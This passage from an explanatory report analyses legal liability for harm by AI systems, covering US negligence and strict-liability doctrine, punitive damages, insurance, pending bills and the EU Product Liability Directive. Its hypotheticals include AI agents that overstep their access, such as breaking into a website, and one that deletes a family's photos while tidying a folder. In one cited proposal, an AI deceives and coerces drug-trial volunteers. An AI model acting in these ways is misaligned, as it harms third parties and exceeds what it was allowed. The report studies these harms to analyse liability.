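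California makes exceptions for people with a special relationship to the defendant. In a 1979 case, a court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose delays in renovating its premises had kept customers away. The wholesaler has no such relationship with the AI developer. If the agent only copied a price list, the wholesaler lost only what it spent investigating the break-in and repairing the login page. Its claim would be stronger if the agent had deleted files or damaged a server, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

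Other claims also have gaps. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent thousands of unwanted emails through Intel's computers. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. The federal hacking statute covers the cost of investigating a break-in, but only if the defendant meant to gain access. The wholesaler may therefore be unable to recover its loss under the statute, which requires intent, or in negligence, which doesn't require intent but excludes this kind of loss.

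The rule matters even more when an agent disables a service that many others depend on. Suppose an agent damages a hosting company's servers and takes them offline for a day. Repairs cost $300,000, and the company's 50,000 small-business customers lose $200 each, or $10 million in total. If the developer was careless, it would probably owe the hosting company for the repairs, but it would usually owe the small businesses nothing. The developer would pay for about 3% of the harm. The businesses might have a contract claim against the hosting company, but the contract probably limits them to a refund of the day's fee.

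## Should developers pay for harm without proof of fault?

A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing in negligence, even if its product still hurts people. In the running example, a company that used the safer ranking formula would seriously injure 200 young users a year and pay none of them. To compensate those users, the law would have to hold the company liable for running the feed at all. American courts impose that kind of strict liability on a few dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and some scholars and legislators want to add advanced AI. They have a fairly good case for experimental AI agents that harm strangers, but a much weaker one for feeds and chatbots.

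### From reservoirs to AI agents

The doctrine began with *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a case about a flooded coal mine. In 1860 contractors built a reservoir in Lancashire for a mill owner, John Rylands, and failed to seal the old mine shafts beneath it. The water burst through the shafts into a mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had made a "non-natural" use of his land by collecting something likely to do damage if it escaped.

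American courts developed this into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities. Section 520 of the second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

- how high the risk of harm to people, land or belongings is
- how likely it is that any harm will be great
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable the place is
- how far the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

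Section 20 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm sets two conditions for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Unlike the older six-factor test, section 20 does not consider the activity's value to the community. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo predicts that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. That is plausible in the many states that still use the six factors, but a judge applying section 20 would need another reason to reject strict liability.

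| Activity | Highly significant physical risk despite care? | Uncommon? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a social feed | Doubtful: in the example, one extra serious injury a year per 50,000 young users | No | Fails |
| Offering a chatbot | Doubtful: the harm can be fatal but is very rare | No | Fails |
| Testing a frontier agent | Plausible if it could disable a hospital or a power grid | Yes | May pass |
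| Selling an agent to the public | Depends on what it can do | Less so every year | Probably fails |

The small number of companies running large feeds and chatbots does not help plaintiffs. Section 20's drafters regarded gas and electricity lines as common because they reach most homes, even though few companies operate them. Experimental agents are different because the public does not use them or know when a test is under way. The drafters also accepted that a small chance of enormous harm can be a highly significant risk.

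Section 24 would be another obstacle for the girl. It denies strict liability to people who get hurt while seeking a benefit from the dangerous activity, as a vet does when treating a dangerous animal, and she opened the app to watch videos. The doctrine mainly protects strangers to the activity, such as the owner of a house next to a quarry.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Duke law professor Porcaro argues that OpenAI's hacking test is a perfect example of an abnormally dangerous activity, because OpenAI ran an advanced model with few safeguards. But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not data theft. Hugging Face would therefore have a weaker claim for its stolen data than a hospital would have if an agent switched off its ventilators.

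The example is also a weak case for strict liability because negligence law may already cover it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The leak came from somebody's carelessness, which the court said negligence law could deal with. The same reasoning applies if OpenAI could have contained its agents by taking more care, as California alleges in its lawsuit. A plaintiff can plead both negligence and strict liability, but has to argue under the first that care would have been enough to prevent the harm and under the second that it would not.

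The doctrine also does not cover harm that nobody could have known about, because section 20 requires a foreseeable risk. The viewers whose migraines came from an unknown mechanism would still get nothing. The harm must also result from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. In 1954 the Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability after blasting frightened mother minks on a farm into killing their young. Similarly, a developer that was strictly liable for its agents' break-ins would not automatically be liable if an agent gave a tester bad medical advice.

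### Care and the amount of activity

The main economic argument for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell's "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980). Shavell pointed out that the total harm from an activity depends on how carefully people do it and how much of it they do. Negligence law controls the care but not the amount.

Suppose that a developer would earn $100 million by releasing an agent. Without precautions, the expected harm to strangers is $150 million. The best available precautions cost $10 million and reduce the harm to $120 million. Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions, owes nothing for the remaining harm, keeps $90 million and releases the agent. Under strict liability it also has to pay for the harm, so its expected profit in millions is

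100 − 10 − 120 = −30.

The developer therefore cancels the release. That is the right decision, because society as a whole would lose $30 million too.

A jury could in principle find that releasing the agent was itself careless, but courts seldom consider this. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, gives the example of a car crash. The court considers whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the benefits of driving a heavy SUV justified the extra danger to other people. LawAI expects courts to treat AI similarly, checking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

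The same argument applies to the video app. At the earlier figure of $500,000 each, the 200 injuries a year that a careful company still causes would total $100 million. If the company had to pay for them, it would have a reason to send fewer late-night notifications and stop advertising to thirteen-year-olds, even though no jury would call any one notification careless.

If the company were liable simply for running the feed, the girl could also prove causation more easily. The court would compare the app with no app instead of with a careful version of the app, which raises the share of injuries due to the company from 40% to 60%. The many studies that compare using social media with not using it would then be directly relevant.

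### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made one of the most detailed cases for applying strict liability to advanced AI. He wants courts or legislatures to classify training and deploying such systems as abnormally dangerous. But ordinary damages would not cover the worst risks, because some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, and after the very worst, no one would be left to sue.

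In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes making companies pay for such risks before the disaster happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases. In one example, a company has an AI system run a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and can sue for their injuries. The case also shows that the developer released a system that might have done something far worse with more power or a different task.

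Some invented numbers show how large the award would have to be. Suppose the release carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, which the developer will never pay if the disaster bankrupts it. Suppose also that there was a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss like the drug trial, with $20 million of injuries. To make the developer face the full $1 billion in advance, a court would have to award

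$1 billion / 0.1 = $10 billion

in punitive damages whenever the near miss occurs.

That is 500 times the actual injuries. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and that there is no precedent for calculating them from injuries that did not occur. The US Supreme Court also warned in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the potential victim was a party to the case. Since 2007 the Court has barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for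 injuring people outside the case.

A jury would also need a credible estimate of the disaster's probability. If one expert puts it at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, their estimates imply awards of $10 billion and $10 million. Weil hopes that AI safety researchers can help supply the figures, but their estimates differ by at least a factor of 1,000. The proposal is more useful for explaining why ordinary damages are too low than for calculating an award in court.

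In a 2024 RAND primer, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey warn that developers could already face heavy liability under US tort law for large-scale AI damage, especially if they neglect industry-leading practices such as rigorous safety testing. But the outcome is hard to predict, because victims in many states would sue under different rules. The developer or its insurer would often have a strong incentive to settle before a verdict, as the social media companies have done.

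Lawsuits may also discourage developers from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. Strict liability partly avoids this problem, because a company that must pay whether or not it knew of a danger gains nothing by staying ignorant. The punitive damages Weil proposes would bring the problem back, since a developer that reports a near miss nobody else has noticed might owe billions.

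### What if the developer cannot pay?

The RAND primer notes that a large enough disaster could bankrupt the developer. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell showed in a 1986 article that it weakens his argument. Suppose the $120 million of expected harm is a 1% chance of a $12 billion disaster, and that the chance would be 1.25% without precautions. The table gives the developer's expected profit from the release, in millions of dollars.

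| Developer | Negligence, with precautions | Negligence, without | Strict liability, with precautions | Strict liability, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | 90 | −50 | −30 | −50 |
| Can pay at most $1 billion | 90 | 87.5 | 80 | 87.5 |

The poorer developer releases the agent under either strict liability or negligence. Worse, under strict liability it skips the precautions, because they cost $10 million and reduce its expected payment by only $2.5 million. Under negligence it takes them, because they remove its liability altogether.

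Strict liability gives a company a reason to invest in safety if it can pay for the harm it causes, since every accident it prevents saves it the full cost. TechNet (2026), a trade group, told Rhode Island legislators that strict liability removes this incentive, because a company has to pay however careful it was. TechNet has a point about companies that cannot pay. A startup that adapts an open model could not afford a $12 billion disaster, though Meta could, to judge from its settlement with the states.

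### Who would insure the risk?

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. If the developer had to insure the whole $12 billion, the premium would be at least $120 million even with precautions, and the developer would cancel the release. An insurer might also demand tests and inspections before selling the policy, so a company with its own money at stake would be checking safety.

Insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general business policies from January 2026. A small deployer may therefore discover after an accident that its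 ordinary policy does not cover what its agent did. Legislators are adding to insurers' worries. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* lists new bills on subjects including AI companions, chatbot disclosures and individualized pricing.

Insurers have good reason to worry when many of their customers use the same AI model, because one failure can cause losses for all of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $135 million. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. Premiums based on the average would not keep it solvent in such a year.

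A law requiring insurance that nobody sells would in effect ban the activity. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957 and passed the Price-Anderson Act. Plant operators now buy the private insurance that is available and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a cap. A similar pool for frontier developers would give them a reason to watch one another's safety. But a cap would leave victims or taxpayers with the cost of the largest disasters, the ones Weil most wants developers to consider.

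### Open models and benefits to other people

TechNet also objects that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download might have to pay for harm caused by people it has never met. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that the rule could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. Both effects are plausible. The second could occur because a developer that has to pay for harm caused by its customers' products may prefer to build those products itself and control the safeguards.

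*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes an alternative, which is to make whoever runs the model pay for the harm, just as farmers are strictly liable for damage by their animals. But a deployer may know much less about the danger than a farmer does. A farmer can see that a bull is dangerous and build a stronger fence, while a shopkeeper whose AI agent breaks into a website once in 27 years has no warning and cannot retrain the agent.

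TechNet adds that tracing an injury to a particular decision during development is exceptionally hard. Strict liability would make this unnecessary, because the plaintiff would have to show that the system caused the injury, but not which choice of data or reward made it do so. Strict liability would not help someone who cannot show that an AI system was involved, such as a company that knows only that someone has copied its files.

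The most common objection is that strict liability would slow innovation. LawAI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so systems that do more good than harm would still be worth building. This reply depends on the developer being able to collect most of the benefit. Suppose the agent in Shavell's example is also worth $50 million to people who pay nothing for it, such as researchers who build on its published code. Society would then gain 150 − 10 − 120 = $20 million from the release, but the developer would still expect to lose $30 million and would cancel it.

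Under negligence, a developer who takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the remaining harm to strangers, and so may do too much of a risky activity. Strict liability makes the developer pay for that harm, but it can discourage useful activities because developers don't collect all the benefits they create. Either problem can be worse, depending on the system, so there is good reason to limit strict liability to activities whose danger to strangers is probably larger than the benefits the developer doesn't collect. Testing hacking agents fits that description better than selling a general-purpose assistant.

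### Proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Developers could be liable for a defective design, a failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that something was wrong with it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

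The draft SAFE AI Act goes further and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That description fits the case of the agent that broke into the wholesaler's website, but not obviously those of the girl or the families suing OpenAI, because a user is not normally a third party. Hashim and colleagues add that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

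The sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Their November outline also included civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

Lori Trahan, another House Democrat, has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The EU's new product law already allows claims over defective software without proof of fault, but Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for a separate law on AI liability.

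Congress could also restrict liability by overriding state law. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The ban might well have covered a state law imposing strict liability on AI developers, but probably not an ordinary negligence claim. A Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

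Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups urged senators that month not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. They have had some success. Hashim and colleagues find that none of the three leading House and Senate bills in early December would override stronger state laws.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees with Hawley that AI companies should be liable for what their bots do, but disagrees with supporters of liability who see it as a substitute for regulation. The table of expected profits supports Marcus. The threat of damages may not persuade a developer to take precautions if it would go bankrupt before paying for a disaster, but a regulator can order it to take them.

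### Bills in the states

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would treat a developer somewhat like the AI system's employer. The developer would be liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" if the system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime for an adult human. If a claim depends on a state of mind, the court would presume the system had the one a person acting that way would have had. The developer would escape this liability if the user, or a company that had modified the system, intended the conduct or caused it through negligence.

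Under this bill, the wholesaler would have a good claim against the developer, because a person who broke through a login page would be committing a crime. But the bill does not define "injuries", so a court would have to decide whether a purely financial loss counts. Strangely, the bill would also take away the wholesaler's strict liability claim against the developer if the shopkeeper had carelessly switched off a safety setting. The wholesaler might then be left with a defendant who cannot pay.

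The bill might even take away rights that victims already have. A developer would have an "absolute defense" if its system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or if it merely performed worse than expected and did nothing that would be wrongful for a human. An earlier version, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), allowed these defences only against strict liability. The 2026 version extends them to liability "under the common law or existing statutes". A chatbot company could therefore defeat an ordinary design-defect claim by showing that its product was as careful as a human adviser, even if a safer design would have cost almost nothing. In March a committee set the bill aside for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

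New York's bill would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using them, and has been in committee since January (BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025)). New Jersey's bill would instead protect users. Chatbot providers would have a duty to ensure that their products do not injure users, and could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care (Giella's *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026)). Under such a law, Adam Raine's parents would no longer have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death. The New Jersey bill was in committee in November.

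In July, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a model bill for states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and impose strict liability for catastrophes. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not argue in defence that its model had acted unexpectedly, or use a contract to pass the cost to a deployer. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use of them.

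The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would not apply to the imaginary feed. It might cover more chatbots than its title suggests, because the 500 injuries can accumulate over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The chatbot in the earlier example has 50 dangerous conversations a day, or about 18,000 a year. If one in 30 led to a substantial illness, the resulting 600 or so cases would put its developer over the threshold without a single catastrophic event.

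### Shields for developers

Other bills would offer companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability the stick and immunity the carrot, which is meant to encourage companies to disclose what they know. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025)).

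In Illinois, OpenAI has supported a bill that would limit liability for large disasters. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect a company that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. It covers harms such as death or serious injury to 100 people and property damage of $1 billion, which are close to the thresholds at which the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability. Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed an opposing bill.

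The Illinois shield is hard to justify on Shavell's reasoning. A developer that has published its reports could cause a disaster through carelessness and owe nothing, as long as it was not reckless. Bankruptcy already protects developers from part of the cost of very large harms, and the shield would protect them from the rest. A better safe harbour would excuse a company only from punitive damages, or only if it had passed an independent safety test.

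In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a different response to accidents. He told a Salesforce conference that some are "unavoidable with new technology" and that AI companies should copy aviation's system of reporting and investigation, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). This could help developers learn from one another's failures, but it would not decide who pays. American aviation law even bars plaintiffs from using the accident board's reports in a damages suit, although they can use its investigators' factual findings. Altman's remark that some accidents are unavoidable might be more useful to plaintiffs, because section 20 requires a risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care.

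## How does the EU's new Product Liability Directive treat software that learns?

The European Union has already adopted a form of strict liability for commercial software, while American legislators are still debating strict liability for AI. The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. A maker that still controls its software also remains liable for defects that arise as the software learns. Both rules would help the girl in the running example if she lived in Europe. Her biggest problem would be that the Directive covers software but not information, and courts have not yet decided which one a feed's ranking is.

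The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) takes effect through national laws. Article 3 bars member states from making those laws stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except where it gives them a choice. Several of the passages most relevant to AI are in the recitals, numbered paragraphs that are not binding but help courts interpret the articles.

### Who can claim, and for what?

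Under Article 5, only individuals can claim compensation. The usual defendant is the manufacturer, which includes any business that puts its own name on the product. A firm that sells a chatbot under its own brand is a manufacturer even if another company trained the model. The model's developer can also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the victim can collect full compensation from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

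The directive covers free apps as long as a business supplies them, and terms of use cannot take away an injured person's claim. The main exception is free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for it.

Article 6 limits claims to death and personal injury, damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, and loss of data. Personal injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health. Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination, though victims may still sue for these harms under other laws.

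| What happened | Is the loss covered? |
|---|---|
| The girl develops an eating disorder | Yes, with a medical diagnosis |
| A boy feels worse about his looks but is not ill | No |
| An AI agent told to tidy a folder deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes, at least for the cost of restoring them |
| The agent deletes a shopkeeper's customer database | No, because the data are for work |
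| The agent breaks into a wholesaler's website, and the wholesaler pays for an investigation | No, because the wholesaler lost only money |
| A job ad never reaches a qualified woman because the system predicts that men will click | No, because this is discrimination |

The directive allows claims for psychological injury, while some American states require physical injury for a product claim. Its rule on data is narrow and excludes even files that people use partly for work, because the drafters feared too many lawsuits.

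For AI agents that handle money, the Directive's exclusion of financial loss may matter most. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The Directive would not shift those losses to the bank.

### Is a feed's ranking software or information?

Recital 13 treats software as a product whether it runs on a phone or reaches the user through the cloud, which settles for the EU the dispute over tangibility that has divided American judges. But information is not a product, so the Directive does not apply to the content of media files or e-books. Recital 17 also excludes services as such, although a digital service that a product needs to work counts as a component. The girl's app would be useless without the ranking system on the company's servers, so she can argue that the ranking is part of the app. The diet video is a media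 file, so she cannot sue under the Directive over what it shows.

The company's best precedent is a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to cover the sore area with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader tried it for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was not one of the newspaper's own characteristics. The company would argue that its feed likewise only carries the videos that hurt the girl.

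She could answer that the order in which an app shows videos is a characteristic of the app. Recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and running the formula kept putting diet videos in front of her. This seems the better reading, because a recommender can hardly hurt anyone except through what it selects. Treating the selection as information would exempt recommenders almost entirely, even though the recital expressly includes AI systems. A court worried about free expression might still decide otherwise.

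If she wins that argument, Article 13 gives her an advantage that American plaintiffs lack, because a maker's liability does not shrink when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. In the earlier example, about 370 of the 400 preventable injuries depended on both the formula and the dangerous videos. An American court might leave those 370 out, but under the Directive, the uploaders' part in them would not reduce what the company owes.

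In Europe, the Digital Services Act protects an online service from liability for illegal content that its users store, unless the service knows about it. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that YouTube does not lose this kind of protection merely by recommending videos based on users' profiles. The company would certainly cite this protection against the girl's claim, but it fits the claim badly, because the diet video is probably legal and she objects to the company's own formula.

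Chatbots differ because the software itself generates the harmful information. If a chatbot had generated the horseradish advice, the mistake would come from how its maker had trained and tested the model. That would make it much more like a characteristic of the product than a misprint in a newspaper is. Many chatbots produce almost nothing but text, so if a court excluded text, a law meant to cover AI would barely apply to them.

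### What safety are people entitled to expect?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The court also considers the needs of the product's intended users and its foreseeable uses, which, according to recital 31, include the predictable behaviour of children. An app that accepts fifteen-year-olds therefore has to be reasonably safe for a fifteen-year-old who watches too much.

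The directive's test for defects resembles the American consumer expectations test, but a company would gain little by arguing that its users had come to expect the harm, because people can expect a danger without being obliged to accept it. Warnings also count for less, because a company cannot make a defective product safe by listing its side effects.

Article 7 requires courts to consider, among other circumstances, a product's ability to keep learning. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect, so the recital probably means that manufacturers can't escape liability for a defect because the behaviour was unexpected, rather than that they are liable for every harm their systems learn to cause. On that reading, a feed that learned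 to show diet videos to girls who search for running plans is just as defective as one whose engineers programmed it to do so.

The Directive also handles changing products better than American law, under which courts judge a product as it was when the maker distributed it. If the maker keeps control after that, a European court judges the product as it was when it left the maker's control. A maker has control for as long as it can supply updates. The video company can change its ranking at any time, so the court can judge the version that ranked the girl's videos.

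Under Article 11, manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect lies in software they control. Developers of feeds and hosted chatbots therefore cannot avoid liability on the ground that the system learned the harmful behaviour after release, though some American scholars have suggested that such learning might relieve designers of liability. A developer that publishes a model for download and cannot update the copies may still be able to argue that the defect arose after release. Anyone who substantially modifies such a model and then supplies it commercially is liable as its manufacturer.

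Unlike the American Restatement, the Directive does not require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, but in practice she would still want one. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a car whose airbags had gone off without a collision, allegedly causing the driver's stroke. Applying the old directive's similar definition of a defect, the court treated the feasibility and cost of a safer design as relevant. The girl's proposed penalty for dangerous dieting videos would therefore be useful evidence in Germany too. But if the company adopts the penalty in June, Article 7 prevents a court from finding the May version defective for that reason alone.

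### Getting the evidence

In much of Europe, people who sue a company cannot demand its files as widely as American plaintiffs can in discovery. Article 9 gives them a limited version of that right. Once the girl presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her diagnosis, her viewing history and published research, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

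She could ask for the weights, the ranking logs and the results of any test of a safer formula. Under recital 42, the company may also have to compile new documents from its data, which would help her because most judges could not use a raw log of millions of predictions.

For some countries this is a large change. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents. The details will vary by country. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order newly compiled documents. Finland's draft only requires companies to present existing evidence and does not let courts fine a company that refuses. Refusing would still be risky, because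 the court must then presume that the product was defective.

Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that overwrites its ranking model every night has no old version to disclose, and the presumption of defectiveness may not apply. Recital 46 closes this gap only where the product lacked a legally required ability to log its operation.

### When must a court presume a defect or its effect?

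Article 10 contains four other presumptions, all of which the company can rebut:

- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The court presumes a defect.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The court presumes a defect.
- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The court presumes causation.
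- Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court presumes whichever she could not prove, or both.

The malfunction rule would help the family whose agent deleted its photos, but not the girl, because her feed worked as designed. Her lawyer might argue that the company broke its duty under the Digital Services Act to protect minors, but the company would reply that the Act regulates services and is not a product safety law. The presumption about typical damage depends mainly on similar cases, according to recital 47, and the first people to sue over a feed will have few to cite.

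Her best route is therefore to claim excessive difficulty. The drafters had AI in mind here, since Recital 48 mentions both machine learning and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the model works.

How much this helps depends on what "likely" means, which the Directive does not define. Many European courts normally require a high degree of probability. If a court took that to mean 90%, statistics alone could prove causation only if the company's formula made the illness ten times as common as the safer formula does. If "likely" means more than 50%, doubling the risk is enough, which is roughly the rule some American courts already apply.

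On the earlier figures, the choice of formula accounts for 40% of injuries among all young users and 67% among those who had searched for diets or exercise. The girl would need the second figure to show a probability above 50%. But under recital 48 the defect need only be "a likely cause of the damage", so a court might accept a lower probability. The company could then try to rebut the presumption with her school nurse's notes, if they show that she was skipping meals before she installed the app.

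The presumption may help her more in proving the defect. When the evidence on the cost of a safer formula is inconclusive, she loses under the American Restatement and wins under California's *Barker* rule. The Directive falls between the two. She has to show that the feed was likely defective, and the company then has to prove that it was not.

Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. National laws may add to the uncertainty. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than the Directive's "excessive difficulties". The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

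### Harm that nobody could have discovered

A court could well find that the feed that triggers migraines through an unknown mechanism is defective, because people are entitled to expect that a video app will not do this. Since liability is strict, the viewers would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the harm. But under the development-risk defence in Article 11, the company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge.

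Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew, so a startup cannot defend itself by saying it employed no doctors. Discovering a defect may also require much less than explaining it. If a routine comparison of two versions of the feed would have revealed more headaches among users of one, a court could find the defect discoverable even if no neurologist could have explained the cause.

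The defence also does not cover a known danger that is merely hard to find, if courts follow an English ruling from 2001, when Britain was still in the EU. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before any test could detect the virus in donated blood. The judge held that the blood service could not use the defence, because experts already knew that some bags carried the infection. Similarly, the maker of the chatbot that encourages one user in 10 million to stop eating knows the danger exists, so it cannot rely on a million test sessions in which this did not happen.

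As in negligence, though, developers' general knowledge that AI systems exploit their objectives should not be enough. The experts in the blood case knew about a particular disease, and a court should similarly require knowledge of the kind of harm that occurred, or at least of a practical way to detect it.

A company that keeps control of its product after release can still use this defence, although it can no longer argue that the defect arose after release. Its control does affect the date on which the court judges the state of knowledge. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A company might argue that the word "or" lets it choose the launch date. But recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a company has to keep up with the science. If researchers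 describe the migraine mechanism in March and the company does not change the feed, viewers who fall ill in April should be able to recover damages.

Article 18 lets member states drop the development risk defence. They can keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the Commission. They can also pass new laws that exclude it for specific categories of product, if those laws are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government could in principle use this power for AI agents.

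So far most countries are keeping the defence. Freeman and colleagues list Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular products. Germany's exception concerns genetic engineering and Hungary's concerns medicines, so neither helps people injured by software. Finland has long excluded the defence, and its draft law would continue to do so. Under EU rules on which country's law applies, people can usually rely on the law of the country where they live if the company marketed the product there. A Finnish viewer could therefore be entitled to compensation for harm from the same clips for which a Swedish viewer would receive nothing.

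### Apps that are already on the market

The Directive applies to products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it does not automatically cover every app in use after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. This matters a great deal for the girl, because lawyers disputed whether the 1985 directive covered software at all, and it has none of the new rules on disclosure and presumptions.

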